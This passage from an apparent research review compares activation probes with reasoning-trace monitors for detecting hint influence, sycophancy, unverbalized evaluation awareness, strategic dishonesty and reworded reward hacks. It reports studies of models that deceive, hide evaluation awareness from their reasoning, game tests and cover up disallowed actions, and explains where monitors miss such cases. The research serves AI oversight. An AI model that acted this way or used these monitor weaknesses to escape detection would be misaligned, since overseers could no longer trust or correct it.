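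The text monitors did better in mathematics because the hint's influence left a visible contradiction. On the original mathematics questions, the answer conflicted with the last calculation in 79% of the cases where the model had relied on the hint, and in 4% of the others. A plausible reason for a common-sense answer is much easier to write than a calculation that arrives at a given number. However, a model that researchers have trained to follow hints may leave more obvious contradictions than one that follows them without such training.

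Hinting only at correct answers introduces another confound, since the hint can change the answer only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting difficult questions. Angdembay and colleagues, whose hints also pointed to the right answer, tested for this by comparing their probes with two baselines. Their probes had an AUROC of 0.752 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.835 for Qwen2.5 7B. Probes given only the question reached 0.646 and 0.664, and a text classifier reached 0.611 and 0.751. The main probes therefore beat the better baseline by about 0.11 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen.

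They had also deleted the hint before recording the activations. This stopped the probe from simply detecting the hint, but the activations then depended only on the question and the trace, so a good enough reader of the text could in principle have found the same signal.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied it in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, a simulated user shared a worry or a personal story, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko used only questions that the model usually got right without this pressure.

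Duszenko sampled 20 continuations from before and after each sentence of the trace to find where a model became sycophantic. A sentence was a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the share of right answers by at least 50 percentage points, and a correct anchor if it raised that share by as much. Linear probes distinguished the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%.

Probes at the last token of the prompt had a balanced accuracy of only 55% to 68%, which rose to between 73% and 78% at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. Both this result and that of Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probes, which seems to conflict with it, are consistent with a model that leans towards the suggestion from the start, and more strongly as it writes. The two studies used different measures, but if the scores in each class follow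 bell curves of equal width, Duszenko's 55% to 68% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57 to 0.75, which overlaps with Mirtaheri and Belkin's range of 0.65 to 0.82. The probes also had different targets, since Duszenko's labels describe sentences and theirs describe answers.

Many of the influences Duszenko studied did appear in the traces. In one trace about tectonic plates, the model gave the destruction of the user's village by a tsunami as a reason to lean towards the wrong answer. With a looser definition of an anchor, a 20-point change, the probe scored 91.9% on a distilled Llama model, compared with 76.7% for a word-frequency classifier. The two tied at about 74% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the classifier scored higher on a Falcon model, by 75.9% to 67.2%. *MONICA* (2025) uses a monitor of this kind to decide when to correct a model's activations during reasoning, which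 worked better than applying the correction without the monitor.

### Recognizing a test without mentioning it

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers usually measure this evaluation awareness by having a language model search traces for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but a low count is hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after each interaction, whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted less often, at a rate of 2.3% compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

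A model's recognition that it is being tested is harder to study than the influence of a hint. A researcher can delete a hint and leave the question intact, but the features that make a prompt look like a test, such as lettered options or a contrived scenario, are often part of the question itself. Following a hint also changes the answer, whereas a model can recognize a test and still give the same answer. Asking the model whether it noticed changes the prompt, and may make it suspect a test when it hadn't before. The source of a prompt doesn't show whether the model suspected a test either, because a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and real users sometimes send prompts that look like tests.

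In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to annotate their Python code more often when a task looked like an evaluation. They resampled each model's reasoning until a detector found no mention of evaluation. The difference in annotations between evaluation and ordinary tasks was still 7.0% in a Nemotron model and 65.3% in a smaller Qwen model.

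Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to label each prompt by adding the sign § to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models called X100 that behave this way. They trained it further to keep the sign, and most talk of evaluation, out of its reasoning. A system prompt then told it that it was an X100 model.

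The model added § to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, 14.8% of its replies to real users' messages and 5.0% of its replies to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Adding a statement to the system prompt that the model was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, and adding a statement that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate below 1% on every dataset tested. The model's use of § therefore depends on what it has been told about its situation. Without such a statement, § appeared mainly on exam-like questions and did not track the suspicions that the original model expressed about a request's purpose.

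Donnelly and colleagues built their detectors on the original model, which had never learned what § meant, then applied them to the fine-tuned model before § appeared. Besides ten linear probes, they tried an activation oracle and the Jacobian Lens, which converts an activation into scores for words the model is disposed to produce. The table gives AUROCs from just before the reasoning began, where the detectors did best. "Earlier direction" is one of three directions taken from previous work. WildChat contains real users' messages. EvalAwareBench and Triggers are collections for studying evaluation awareness.

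| Detector | WildChat | BIG-Bench Hard | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Earlier direction | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The BIG-Bench Hard results are weak evidence, because its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without that collection, the best probe's median is 0.527. Even the 0.661 is slightly inflated, since the researchers used the same test results to pick the best of ten probes and the best position. The three earlier directions, and a fourth the researchers made in a similar way, had medians of 0.45 to 0.56.

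Fine-tuning may have changed the activations these detectors rely on, as Cooney and colleagues suspected of their lie detectors. But the earlier direction in the table still affected the fine-tuned model's behavior, even though it could not predict that behavior. Steering along it towards evaluation raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered the rate to 0.2%.

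Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models. They derived a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, it separated real users' messages from MASK test prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But a prompt's score barely predicted whether the model would mention an evaluation. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, about what random directions gave. The models hardly ever mentioned an evaluation, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that the probe failed, but the main evidence for the probe is then that it can distinguish the two sources of prompts.

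### A probe that learned the wording of the prompt

Prompts from different sources also differ in wording, and a probe can learn the wording instead. In one published audit, a researcher trained a probe to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, which fell to 0.50 when the researcher removed a single tag from the prompt. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference. The researcher concluded that the probe had learned the prompt's wording rather than the model's belief.

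Deleting the tag can't by itself prove that the probe was detecting the tag's wording rather than a belief. The model was also supposed to infer from the tag that it was being monitored, so a probe that detected a real belief would have failed without the tag too. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the wording and the situation separately and test the probe on cases where the wording suggests monitoring but the situation doesn't, and the reverse.

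Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. Probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from users' chats, which differ in both format and purpose. Devbunova added users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning test, which look like ordinary conversation. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as an evaluation.

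| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe followed the format almost perfectly. Devbunova matched the benchmark questions and the chats in length, so length does not explain the result. Rewriting the chats in an academic tone, without the benchmark template, had almost no effect.

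*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the second kind of training as recovering a genuine signal of context, but this is doubtful. The probe classified every opening line of a dialogue as an evaluation, even though such lines give a model little reason to suspect a test. It had trained on other lines from the same collection and may have learned their style. A stricter test would use evaluation and deployment prompts from sources not in the training data, in both formats.

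Researchers who use hints can build much of this control into the experiment. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison of motivated and aligned answers, every prompt contained a hint in the same format, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting a hint.

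## What a probe adds for a reader who has the text

An overseer who already runs a trace monitor needs to know how many more bad cases a probe would catch. This can differ greatly from how well the probe does alone. Suppose 100 traces hide something and, for simplicity, neither detector raises false alarms. The trace monitor catches 80 of them. The probe catches only 30, but 18 of those are among the 20 that the monitor missed, so adding the probe raises the total from 80 to 98.

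Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turned this idea into a method. They train one classifier on a baseline B and another on B together with the activation h, then subtract:

added value = performance(B and h) − performance(B).

The more common comparison, performance(h) − performance(B), underrates an activation that lacks information the baseline already supplies. In the language model RoBERTa, that comparison suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. When Hewitt and colleagues also gave the classifier the word itself, they found that only the information available from the word alone had faded. Information that depends on context, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, lasted into much deeper layers.

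For a reasoning model, B should consist of the prompt, the trace and the score of a good text reader trained on the same labels. Few experiments use a baseline this strong. Subhnil and colleagues measured added value in this sense by adding a probe to a text baseline, but that baseline used only eleven features of the trace.

### How activations can tell a reader anything new

A model computes its activations from the text and its weights. Anyone who has both can compute the activations too, so the activations contain nothing that the text and weights lack. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes this point with the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a message can't add information about anything the message describes:

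I(h; Y) ≤ I(text; Y).

Here Y is the property of interest, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The paper concludes that a model's representation of a sentence contains as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, and that probing may therefore lack a sound basis.

The same argument applies to trace monitoring. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proves that an ideal activation monitor can outperform an ideal trace monitor only to the extent that the activations contain relevant information beyond the prompt and the trace. For a fixed, known model of the standard design, the prompt and the trace determine the activations, so the activations add no such information and the two ideal monitors perform equally well.

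Real monitors are limited in what they can extract from a text. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this kind of limit by comparing an encrypted document with a readable copy. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract. But a reader without the key can use only the readable copy. They therefore measure usable information, which is the information that a limited class of readers, such as linear classifiers, can extract. Computation can increase usable information even though it can't increase mutual information.

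The board game Othello is a clean example because the list of moves determines the position and color of every disc. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reexamined published probes on a model trained on such lists. A classifier that used who had placed each disc, but did not compute which discs later flipped, labeled squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" with an accuracy of 0.81. A linear probe on the model's activations reached 0.99 because the model had already computed the flips.

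A probe can also use facts stored in the model's weights, such as a hidden goal, that a reader with only the text does not know. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested 20 models fine-tuned to conceal one of five words, and linear probes distinguished the words even when the text was the same. But each model hid only one word, so a probe could partly succeed by recognizing the model, unless the researchers kept whole models out of the probe's training data.

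The remaining explanation for a probe's advantage is that the text reader was weak, in which case a better reader would remove the advantage. A stronger reader may also be able to redo the model's computation, though a probe would still take less compute. Even a stronger reader could not recover a secret that leaves no mark on the text, but questioning the model might reveal it, as self-reports often did in the tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues.

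### Text-only baselines

The usual way to check for a weak reader is to train a classifier on the words alone. The most common choice is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its simplest form, it gives each word in a trace the weight

count × ln(N / n),

where N is the number of traces in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 traces, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of zero, while one that appears in ten gets 4.6 per use. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these weights. It ignores word order, apart from short phrases in some versions.

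Such a crude classifier often does very well. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), it detected toxic text and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training) with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), its AUROC for sycophantic responses was 0.84 to 0.97, which was 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes.

Garg puts a probe's score on a scale that runs from a floor, which is what a simple description of the input already predicts, to a ceiling, which is the best score the full input allows:

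share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Some published probes predict a user's age, gender, education or social class from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's floor, the accuracy of a classifier that used only short word sequences, was already 0.92 to 0.98 because the conversations had been written to reveal those attributes. Other probes judge whether a statement is true. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of statements about numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations, where it scored 0.49, about the same as chance. The published probes had reached 0.97. With the ceiling set to 1, they recovered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 94% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

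This is strong evidence that the probe does more than recognize wording, but it isn't evidence that the probe would help a competent reader, since anyone who knows Spanish can judge the translations from the text. Similarly, the activation-based classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* beat word counts on sentiment by 0.97 to 0.83, partly because word counts misjudge phrases such as "not bad" that any human reader would understand. The sycophancy paper goes too far when it takes its small gains as a sign of structure that can't be recovered from the text, because a better reader could find more in the text than word counts do.

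For a fair comparison, the text classifier also needs as many labeled examples as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the text classifier's AUROC on toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. The classifier must also see all the text that produced the activations. Ivanova and colleagues point out that if an experiment hides the start of a trace from the text reader, the later activations still contain information about it, so a probe would have evidence the reader lacks.

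Comparing a trained probe with a language model that receives only instructions is unfair for a related reason. The probe has been fitted to hundreds or thousands of examples, which show how the label is applied in practice, how common it is and where to put the threshold. The language model has only a description to go on. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) ranks a probe highest among the detectors that passed its tests, but warns that the probe's score isn't comparable with the others because only the probe had been fitted to data from the task. The comparison by Chan and colleagues had this weakness too, since the one text model they trained was small. Training the text model can close much of the gap. In the mathematics tests by Ferreira and colleagues, a fine-tuned text classifier came within 0.02 of the probe.

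An overseer may still care about the unequal comparison between a trained probe and a prompted monitor, because the monitor can look for misbehavior even when nobody has collected examples of it. But once an overseer has enough labels to train a probe, the relevant alternative is a text reader trained on the same labels.

### Before and after the reasoning

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compares a probe with word counts at different points in a trace. Its assistant, built on Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak up, for instance to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. Mendi and Bent trained linear probes to predict this decision and chose the layer without using the test data. They compared only conversations of the same kind, because a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting a conversation's source.

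Before the reasoning began, the probe had an AUROC of 0.664 and word counts had 0.631, a difference well within the margins of error. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the trace, then rose to 0.976 at the end. For a version of the model trained to answer without reasoning, however, a probe on the prompt's activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for word counts.

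These results support the view that the reasoning model made its decision late. They are weaker evidence that the probe adds anything to the text, because the word counts came from the prompt alone, even in the comparison with the probe at the end of the trace. By that point the decision may have been nearly explicit in the trace, and a reader might have predicted it as well as the probe did. Mendi and Bent similarly warn that their probes for the model's reasons may recover the explanation the model has just written. The strongest evidence that the probe adds something here comes from the version that wrote no trace, but even there the overseer could get the decision by letting the model produce one more token.

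### Nine hard trace-reading tasks

Ivanova and colleagues built a broader comparison, with nine tasks that require more than a plain reading of a trace. Some involve predicting what a model will do next, such as whether it will soon stop reasoning or how much confidence it will report. Others involve detecting whether a user's opinion or a professor's hint changed the answer, or whether an answer or the length of a trace is unusual for that model. The researchers usually set the labels by running the model many times from the same point. Most tasks used Qwen3-32B.

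The trained methods were linear probes, attention probes, probes on sparse-autoencoder features and a TF-IDF classifier. The language-model monitor was GPT-5.2, which received a task description and, in some versions, a few examples. For most tasks, the main score is the share of positive cases a method catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly passes. Guessing at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always answering "yes" scores 1 × 0 = 0.

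The trained methods beat the best prompted monitor on six of the nine tasks. On data unlike the training data, each kind of trained method also averaged higher than every version of the monitor across the seven main tasks. But only word counts and attention probes were clearly above chance. Word counts don't use activations, so if they can beat GPT-5.2, much of the advantage must come from having labeled examples.

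The largest gap was in predicting whether Qwen would finish reasoning within 100 tokens. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on the new data, and word counts also beat all the monitors. GPT-5.2 predicted the end far too often, answering "yes" in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the version and its tuning, when only half were positive. The cases were balanced by length, so the trained methods could not succeed just by detecting long traces.

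Another task was to predict whether Gemma 3 27B, after being told repeatedly that its answers were wrong, would use a command it had been told would delete it. Linear probes and sparse-autoencoder probes had the highest main scores, but the monitors that gave a confidence rating had similar AUROCs. These monitors therefore ranked the conversations about as well as the probes did but had worse thresholds.

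The best evidence for using activations comes from a test with a professor's hint. A user mentioned that a Stanford professor favored one option, which was always correct. Each method had to tell whether the model had deferred to the professor or reached the answer independently. The table gives the main score, slightly adjusted for this task. The new questions were about everyday physical problems, such as removing marker from furniture.

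| Method | Questions similar to the training data | New kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |

The monitor was best on familiar material and the probe was best on the new questions, of which there were only 20. In an earlier version, where hints could also point to wrong answers, monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was right. This supports the suspicion that a hint's influence is easy to detect when it produces a visible mistake, as it could in the tests by Mirtaheri and Belkin.

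On other tasks, activations gave little or no advantage. Prompted monitors were better than probes at judging whether a trace was unusually long for its question, perhaps because a language model can estimate how long such a solution should be. For sycophancy, the best monitor scored 0.825 and the linear probe 0.809 on familiar material. Both fell to chance on a new task about sarcasm, where word counts performed best. No method could reliably predict the model's later stated confidence from a trace.

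Ivanova and colleagues caution against concluding that probes are better than language models at monitoring traces, because the trained methods had a natural advantage. They also looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 did poorly. Most of the tasks are artificial, largely because language-model monitors already do well on realistic ones. An overseer therefore can't use the averages to estimate how often a probe would help in ordinary use.

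### When the trace already reveals the deception

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compares a probe with monitors that read the trace on a more realistic problem. Some models answer harmful requests with instructions that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong. QwQ-32B, for example, described how to synthesize two chemicals that do not exist. Every automatic judge in the study that saw only the response mistook such answers for genuinely harmful ones.

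To get reliable labels, the researchers used school mathematics problems rewritten to be about harmful topics, and instructed the models to give false answers to harmful questions. They counted a wrong answer as dishonest if the model could otherwise solve the problem. They trained linear probes using the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and averaged the probes' scores over the trace and the answer. The monitors, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5, read the same trace and answer. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

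| Model | Probe | GPT-4.1 Nano | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 72.6 | 74.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 84.2 | 96.0 |
| Nemotron-14B | 31.6 | 51.1 | 46.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 78.2 | 86.5 |
| Average of all eight models | 49.2 | 43.5 | 47.0 |

For Qwen3-32B, the margins of error are 12 to 15 points, too large to distinguish the three detectors. The paper also reports high agreement between the probe and the monitors, and suggests that the monitors succeeded because the models had written in the trace that they intended to deceive. The probe's average includes the tokens of those statements, so it may have picked up the same evidence.

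The probe is therefore a large improvement for an overseer who sees only responses. For one who can read the traces, its only measurable advantage is that it costs much less to run. A probe would be more useful if it could detect when a model deceives without the trace showing it, but the paper reports that its probes gave no meaningful signal on models with unfaithful traces.

### A probe on the monitor

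A trace monitor is a language model, so an overseer can also put a probe on the monitor's activations. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as monitors. The monitors had to distinguish honest solutions to programming tasks from reward hacks whose reasoning another language model had reworded to sound innocent. The monitors' verdicts had AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.69, while probes on their activations reached 0.94 and 0.98.

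Shiromani and Richter warn against concluding that the monitor recognized the hacks but didn't report them because of the innocent reasoning. They inserted an unmistakable act, the deletion of the tests, and showed the result to the closed commercial monitors used in the rest of their study, not to the Qwen models they had probed. Those monitors caught it every time, whatever the surrounding reasoning, so their verdicts follow the agent's actions when those are clear. The probe had its advantage in cases where the actions look harmless, and there this check can't distinguish a monitor that recognizes a hack but doesn't report it from one that judges the action to be fine.

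The comparison is also between a trained classifier and an untrained verdict. When the smaller monitor was given only the actions, its probe's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.78, so much of the signal came from the reworded reasoning. The probe may have learned to recognize the rewording model's prose. Word counts on the same reasoning would be a simple test of this.

### Decoders that put activations into words

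An ordinary probe can answer only the question it was trained on, while an activation oracle is a language model and can answer many. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduced a method that doesn't need a question. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two models together without labels, and a description is good if the second model can use it to rebuild the activation.

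A decoder could satisfy that requirement by repeating the text near the activation, which researchers call text inversion. This would tell a reader who has the text nothing new. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that decoders can do more. It fine-tuned three versions of each of four models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The decoders, trained only on the original models, named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The user's message and the surrounding formatting were the same for all three versions of a model, so the differences between the descriptions must have come from the weights. Most descriptions didn't mention the secret word, so an auditor who didn't know it would still have to pick it out.

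Decoders can also miss information that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that fine-tuned oracles can miss particular concepts, although simple probes could still detect the hidden words. Access to a model's internals does not always improve an investigation either. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which tools that read these internals gave no measurable help to an AI agent auditing other models.

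### Combining a probe with a trace monitor

Suppose a probe and a trace monitor each catch 80% of bad cases and flag 1% of harmless ones. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad cases, so together they catch 96%. If they miss the same cases, together they catch only 80%. If their false alarms are independent, the pair flags 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of harmless cases.

| Rule | Bad cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
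|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 1% |
| Either one flags, all errors independent | 96% | 1.99% |
| Either one flags, same misses, independent false alarms | 80% | 1.99% |
| Both must flag, all errors independent | 64% | 0.01% |

In the third row, the overseer gets twice the false alarms and catches nothing more. Even the second row overstates the pair's advantage, because a single detector might also catch more if its threshold were lowered until it flagged 2% of harmless cases. Lowering the threshold this way was enough by itself to triple the share caught by the probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on agents' false reports. A fair test compares the pair with the better single detector at the same overall rate of false alarms.

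Text monitors tend to miss the same cases. Duzan and Stickland rescored their traces with five monitors that differed in model or instructions, and counted an influence as detected if any of the five found it. In one kind of task, each monitor alone detected 14% to 20% of the influences from casual asides. If their misses had been independent, the five together would have detected at least 1 − 0.86⁵ = 53%, but they detected 21%. In another kind of task, the five together detected 27%, while the best single monitor detected 23%.

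Adding more readers of the same text helps little when the text doesn't show the influence. A probe is more likely to catch different cases because it uses different evidence, but this isn't guaranteed. On strategic dishonesty, the probe and the monitor agreed closely. If two detectors agree on 90% of cases, adding the second can change the first one's verdict on at most 10%.

Most experiments that tested probes combined with a reader of text or files used a simple reader. Adding probes gave Jiang and colleagues a small gain over checks of the agent's files. It also gave Kirin a gain over a correctness baseline, but that gain may have been due to chance.

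*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tried both ways of combining verdicts on the toy task of identifying the indirect object in a sentence with two names. One monitor used sparse-autoencoder features and the other used a handwritten rule about which name appears twice. Flagging a case when either monitor flagged it was no better than using the features alone. Requiring both to flag it removed all false alarms, and the paper describes this as strictly better than either monitor. But the handwritten rule already had no false alarms, so it would have done at least as well alone. None of these three experiments paired a probe with a capable language model that had read the trace.

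## How far a probe carries beyond its training data

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested linear probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers by the model Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A probe trained on simple facts, using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe, scored between 0.374 and 0.984 on the same collections. A probe's high score on held-out examples from its training collection is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on others. Some of the near-perfect scores may come from shortcuts peculiar to one collection, such as the wording of its prompts.

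### What can change

Several things usually change at once between training and use, so a drop in AUROC doesn't show which of them caused it. A fair test changes one thing at a time. It also includes harmless examples of the new kind, because without them a probe that flags everything unfamiliar would look accurate. The test should keep the old threshold too, because a uniform drop in scores can make that threshold useless without changing the AUROC.

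A probe trained on lies about cities may have to detect lies about medicine. Testing this requires true and false statements from a subject absent from the training data, in the same format and of similar difficulty. Moving from MMLU to GPQA-Diamond, for example, changes the subjects but also makes the questions much harder. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on Llama 2 13B to separate right answers from wrong ones, each on one of 18 datasets, and tested them on the others. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes kept more than 80% of the accuracy that training directly on the new dataset would give. This is a low threshold, since if direct training gives 90% accuracy on two-way questions, a probe needs only 72% to pass, and guessing gives 50%. The datasets came from three earlier papers, and the transfer results grouped them by paper, so the format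 of the prompts probably mattered as well as the topic.

A probe may have to detect a kind of misbehavior that was absent from its training data. For example, a probe trained on outright lies may have to catch an agent that leaves out something it knows. To test this, the researcher should remove every example of that kind from the training data, then compare the resulting probe with one trained on that kind. The second probe's performance indicates roughly what was achievable.

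To test a probe on longer texts, a researcher can run it on the same harmful passage inside texts of increasing length, and on harmless texts of the same lengths. Kramár and colleagues did this with prompts of up to about a million tokens, placing each attack before, after or among whole code repositories. Reasoning traces may be harder, because the model can consider a harmful plan and then drop it.

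**Text by another writer.** Lies are easier to collect if another model writes them, but then the monitored model only reads the lie, and its activations may differ from those it has when lying. A fair test is to train the probe on other writers' text and test it on the model's own. Honest and deceptive examples must come from the same writers, or the probe can succeed by recognizing the writer. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on text from other writers. Only two of the models they probed had written any of the training text, 3% and 0.7% of it. The probes still worked on actions that the larger models had chosen themselves. Several other things also changed between training and testing, which would have made a failure hard to interpret but makes the success more impressive.

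**A different model.** Each model needs its own probe, so only the method for building one can carry over, and the test is whether that method works without new tuning. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same four probe designs on nine models, and every design did much worse on the smallest model of each family. For a later version of the same model, the test is whether the old probe still works unchanged. The researchers didn't test this in their hidden-goal experiments, where they trained a separate probe for each fine-tuned model.

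**Spontaneous misbehavior.** In nearly all the examples in this literature, researchers told a model to misbehave or trained it to. A fair test needs misbehavior that nobody asked for, with labels that don't depend on the probe. Cooney and colleagues came closer to this by moving from instructed lies to trained ones, on which most of their detectors did much worse. Developers now have some real incidents to test on. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that Anthropic has investigated what the models were "thinking" when they acted. Running an existing probe, with its old threshold, on activations from such incidents and from similar harmless runs would be a better test than another staged scenario, although a handful of incidents would give only a rough estimate of recall.

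### One general probe or many targeted ones

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organizations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train a probe for each. Their argument starts from their training method, in which they give the model a system prompt telling it either to be honest or to deceive, and supply the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They train the probe to identify which prompt the model received. They exclude the last five tokens, so the probe's training data consists of fragments such as "The blue whale is the", which end before the statement has become true or false.

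They trained 2,000 such probes, varying the pair of prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. They then wrote 16 pairs of prompts, each aimed at one kind of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or white lies. The table gives AUROCs for five of the ten collections and the average of all ten.

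| Collection | Standard prompts | Best targeted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single pair, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged only 0.721. The standard prompts can also produce false positives. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in the 737 MAX before its crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe aimed at outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react to a model departing from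 what its role calls for. The standard probe also flagged harmless fiction.

The average of 0.797 is too optimistic because the best targeted probe for each collection was picked using the test results. The largest gain is also partly an artifact. The standard probe's AUROC of 0.374 means that it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Anyone with enough labels to pick the best probe could also have reversed that ranking, which would raise the standard probe's AUROC to 0.626 and reduce the targeted probe's lead on that collection from 0.323 to 0.071.

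Two further experiments address the selection problem. When the researchers picked the best of the 16 probes on half of a collection, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a new test set for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 sets but ranked among the top three on only 8. Many of the targeted probes gave similar scores, and the 16 formed four groups. Matching a probe to its target can therefore help, but the model doesn't have a separate signal for each of the 16 kinds of deception.

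Some of the ten collections come from Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in 2025 to compare lie detectors. It covers lies told because of a prompt and lies that models learned in training. Cooney and colleagues also tested the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and the classifier based on unrelated questions, and report that both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many Liars' Bench settings. This supports the view that success on one kind of lie seldom carries over to the rest, though a threshold that doesn't fit the data can also lower balanced accuracy.

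The benchmark's definition of a lie may also explain part of the poor result. Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie if the model holds the opposite belief in any context, whereas Cooney and colleagues require the model to hold that belief in the context where it makes the statement. Under the broader definition, the model that promotes Bird Labs only to enterprise customers would also be lying when it tells free customers that it does not promote Bird Labs, and a probe that did not flag this denial would be marked wrong. Cooney and colleagues also found mislabeled examples in the benchmark's Harm Pressure setting, in which models lie to prevent harm. But they credit the benchmark's creators with checking what their trained models believed, which few others had done.

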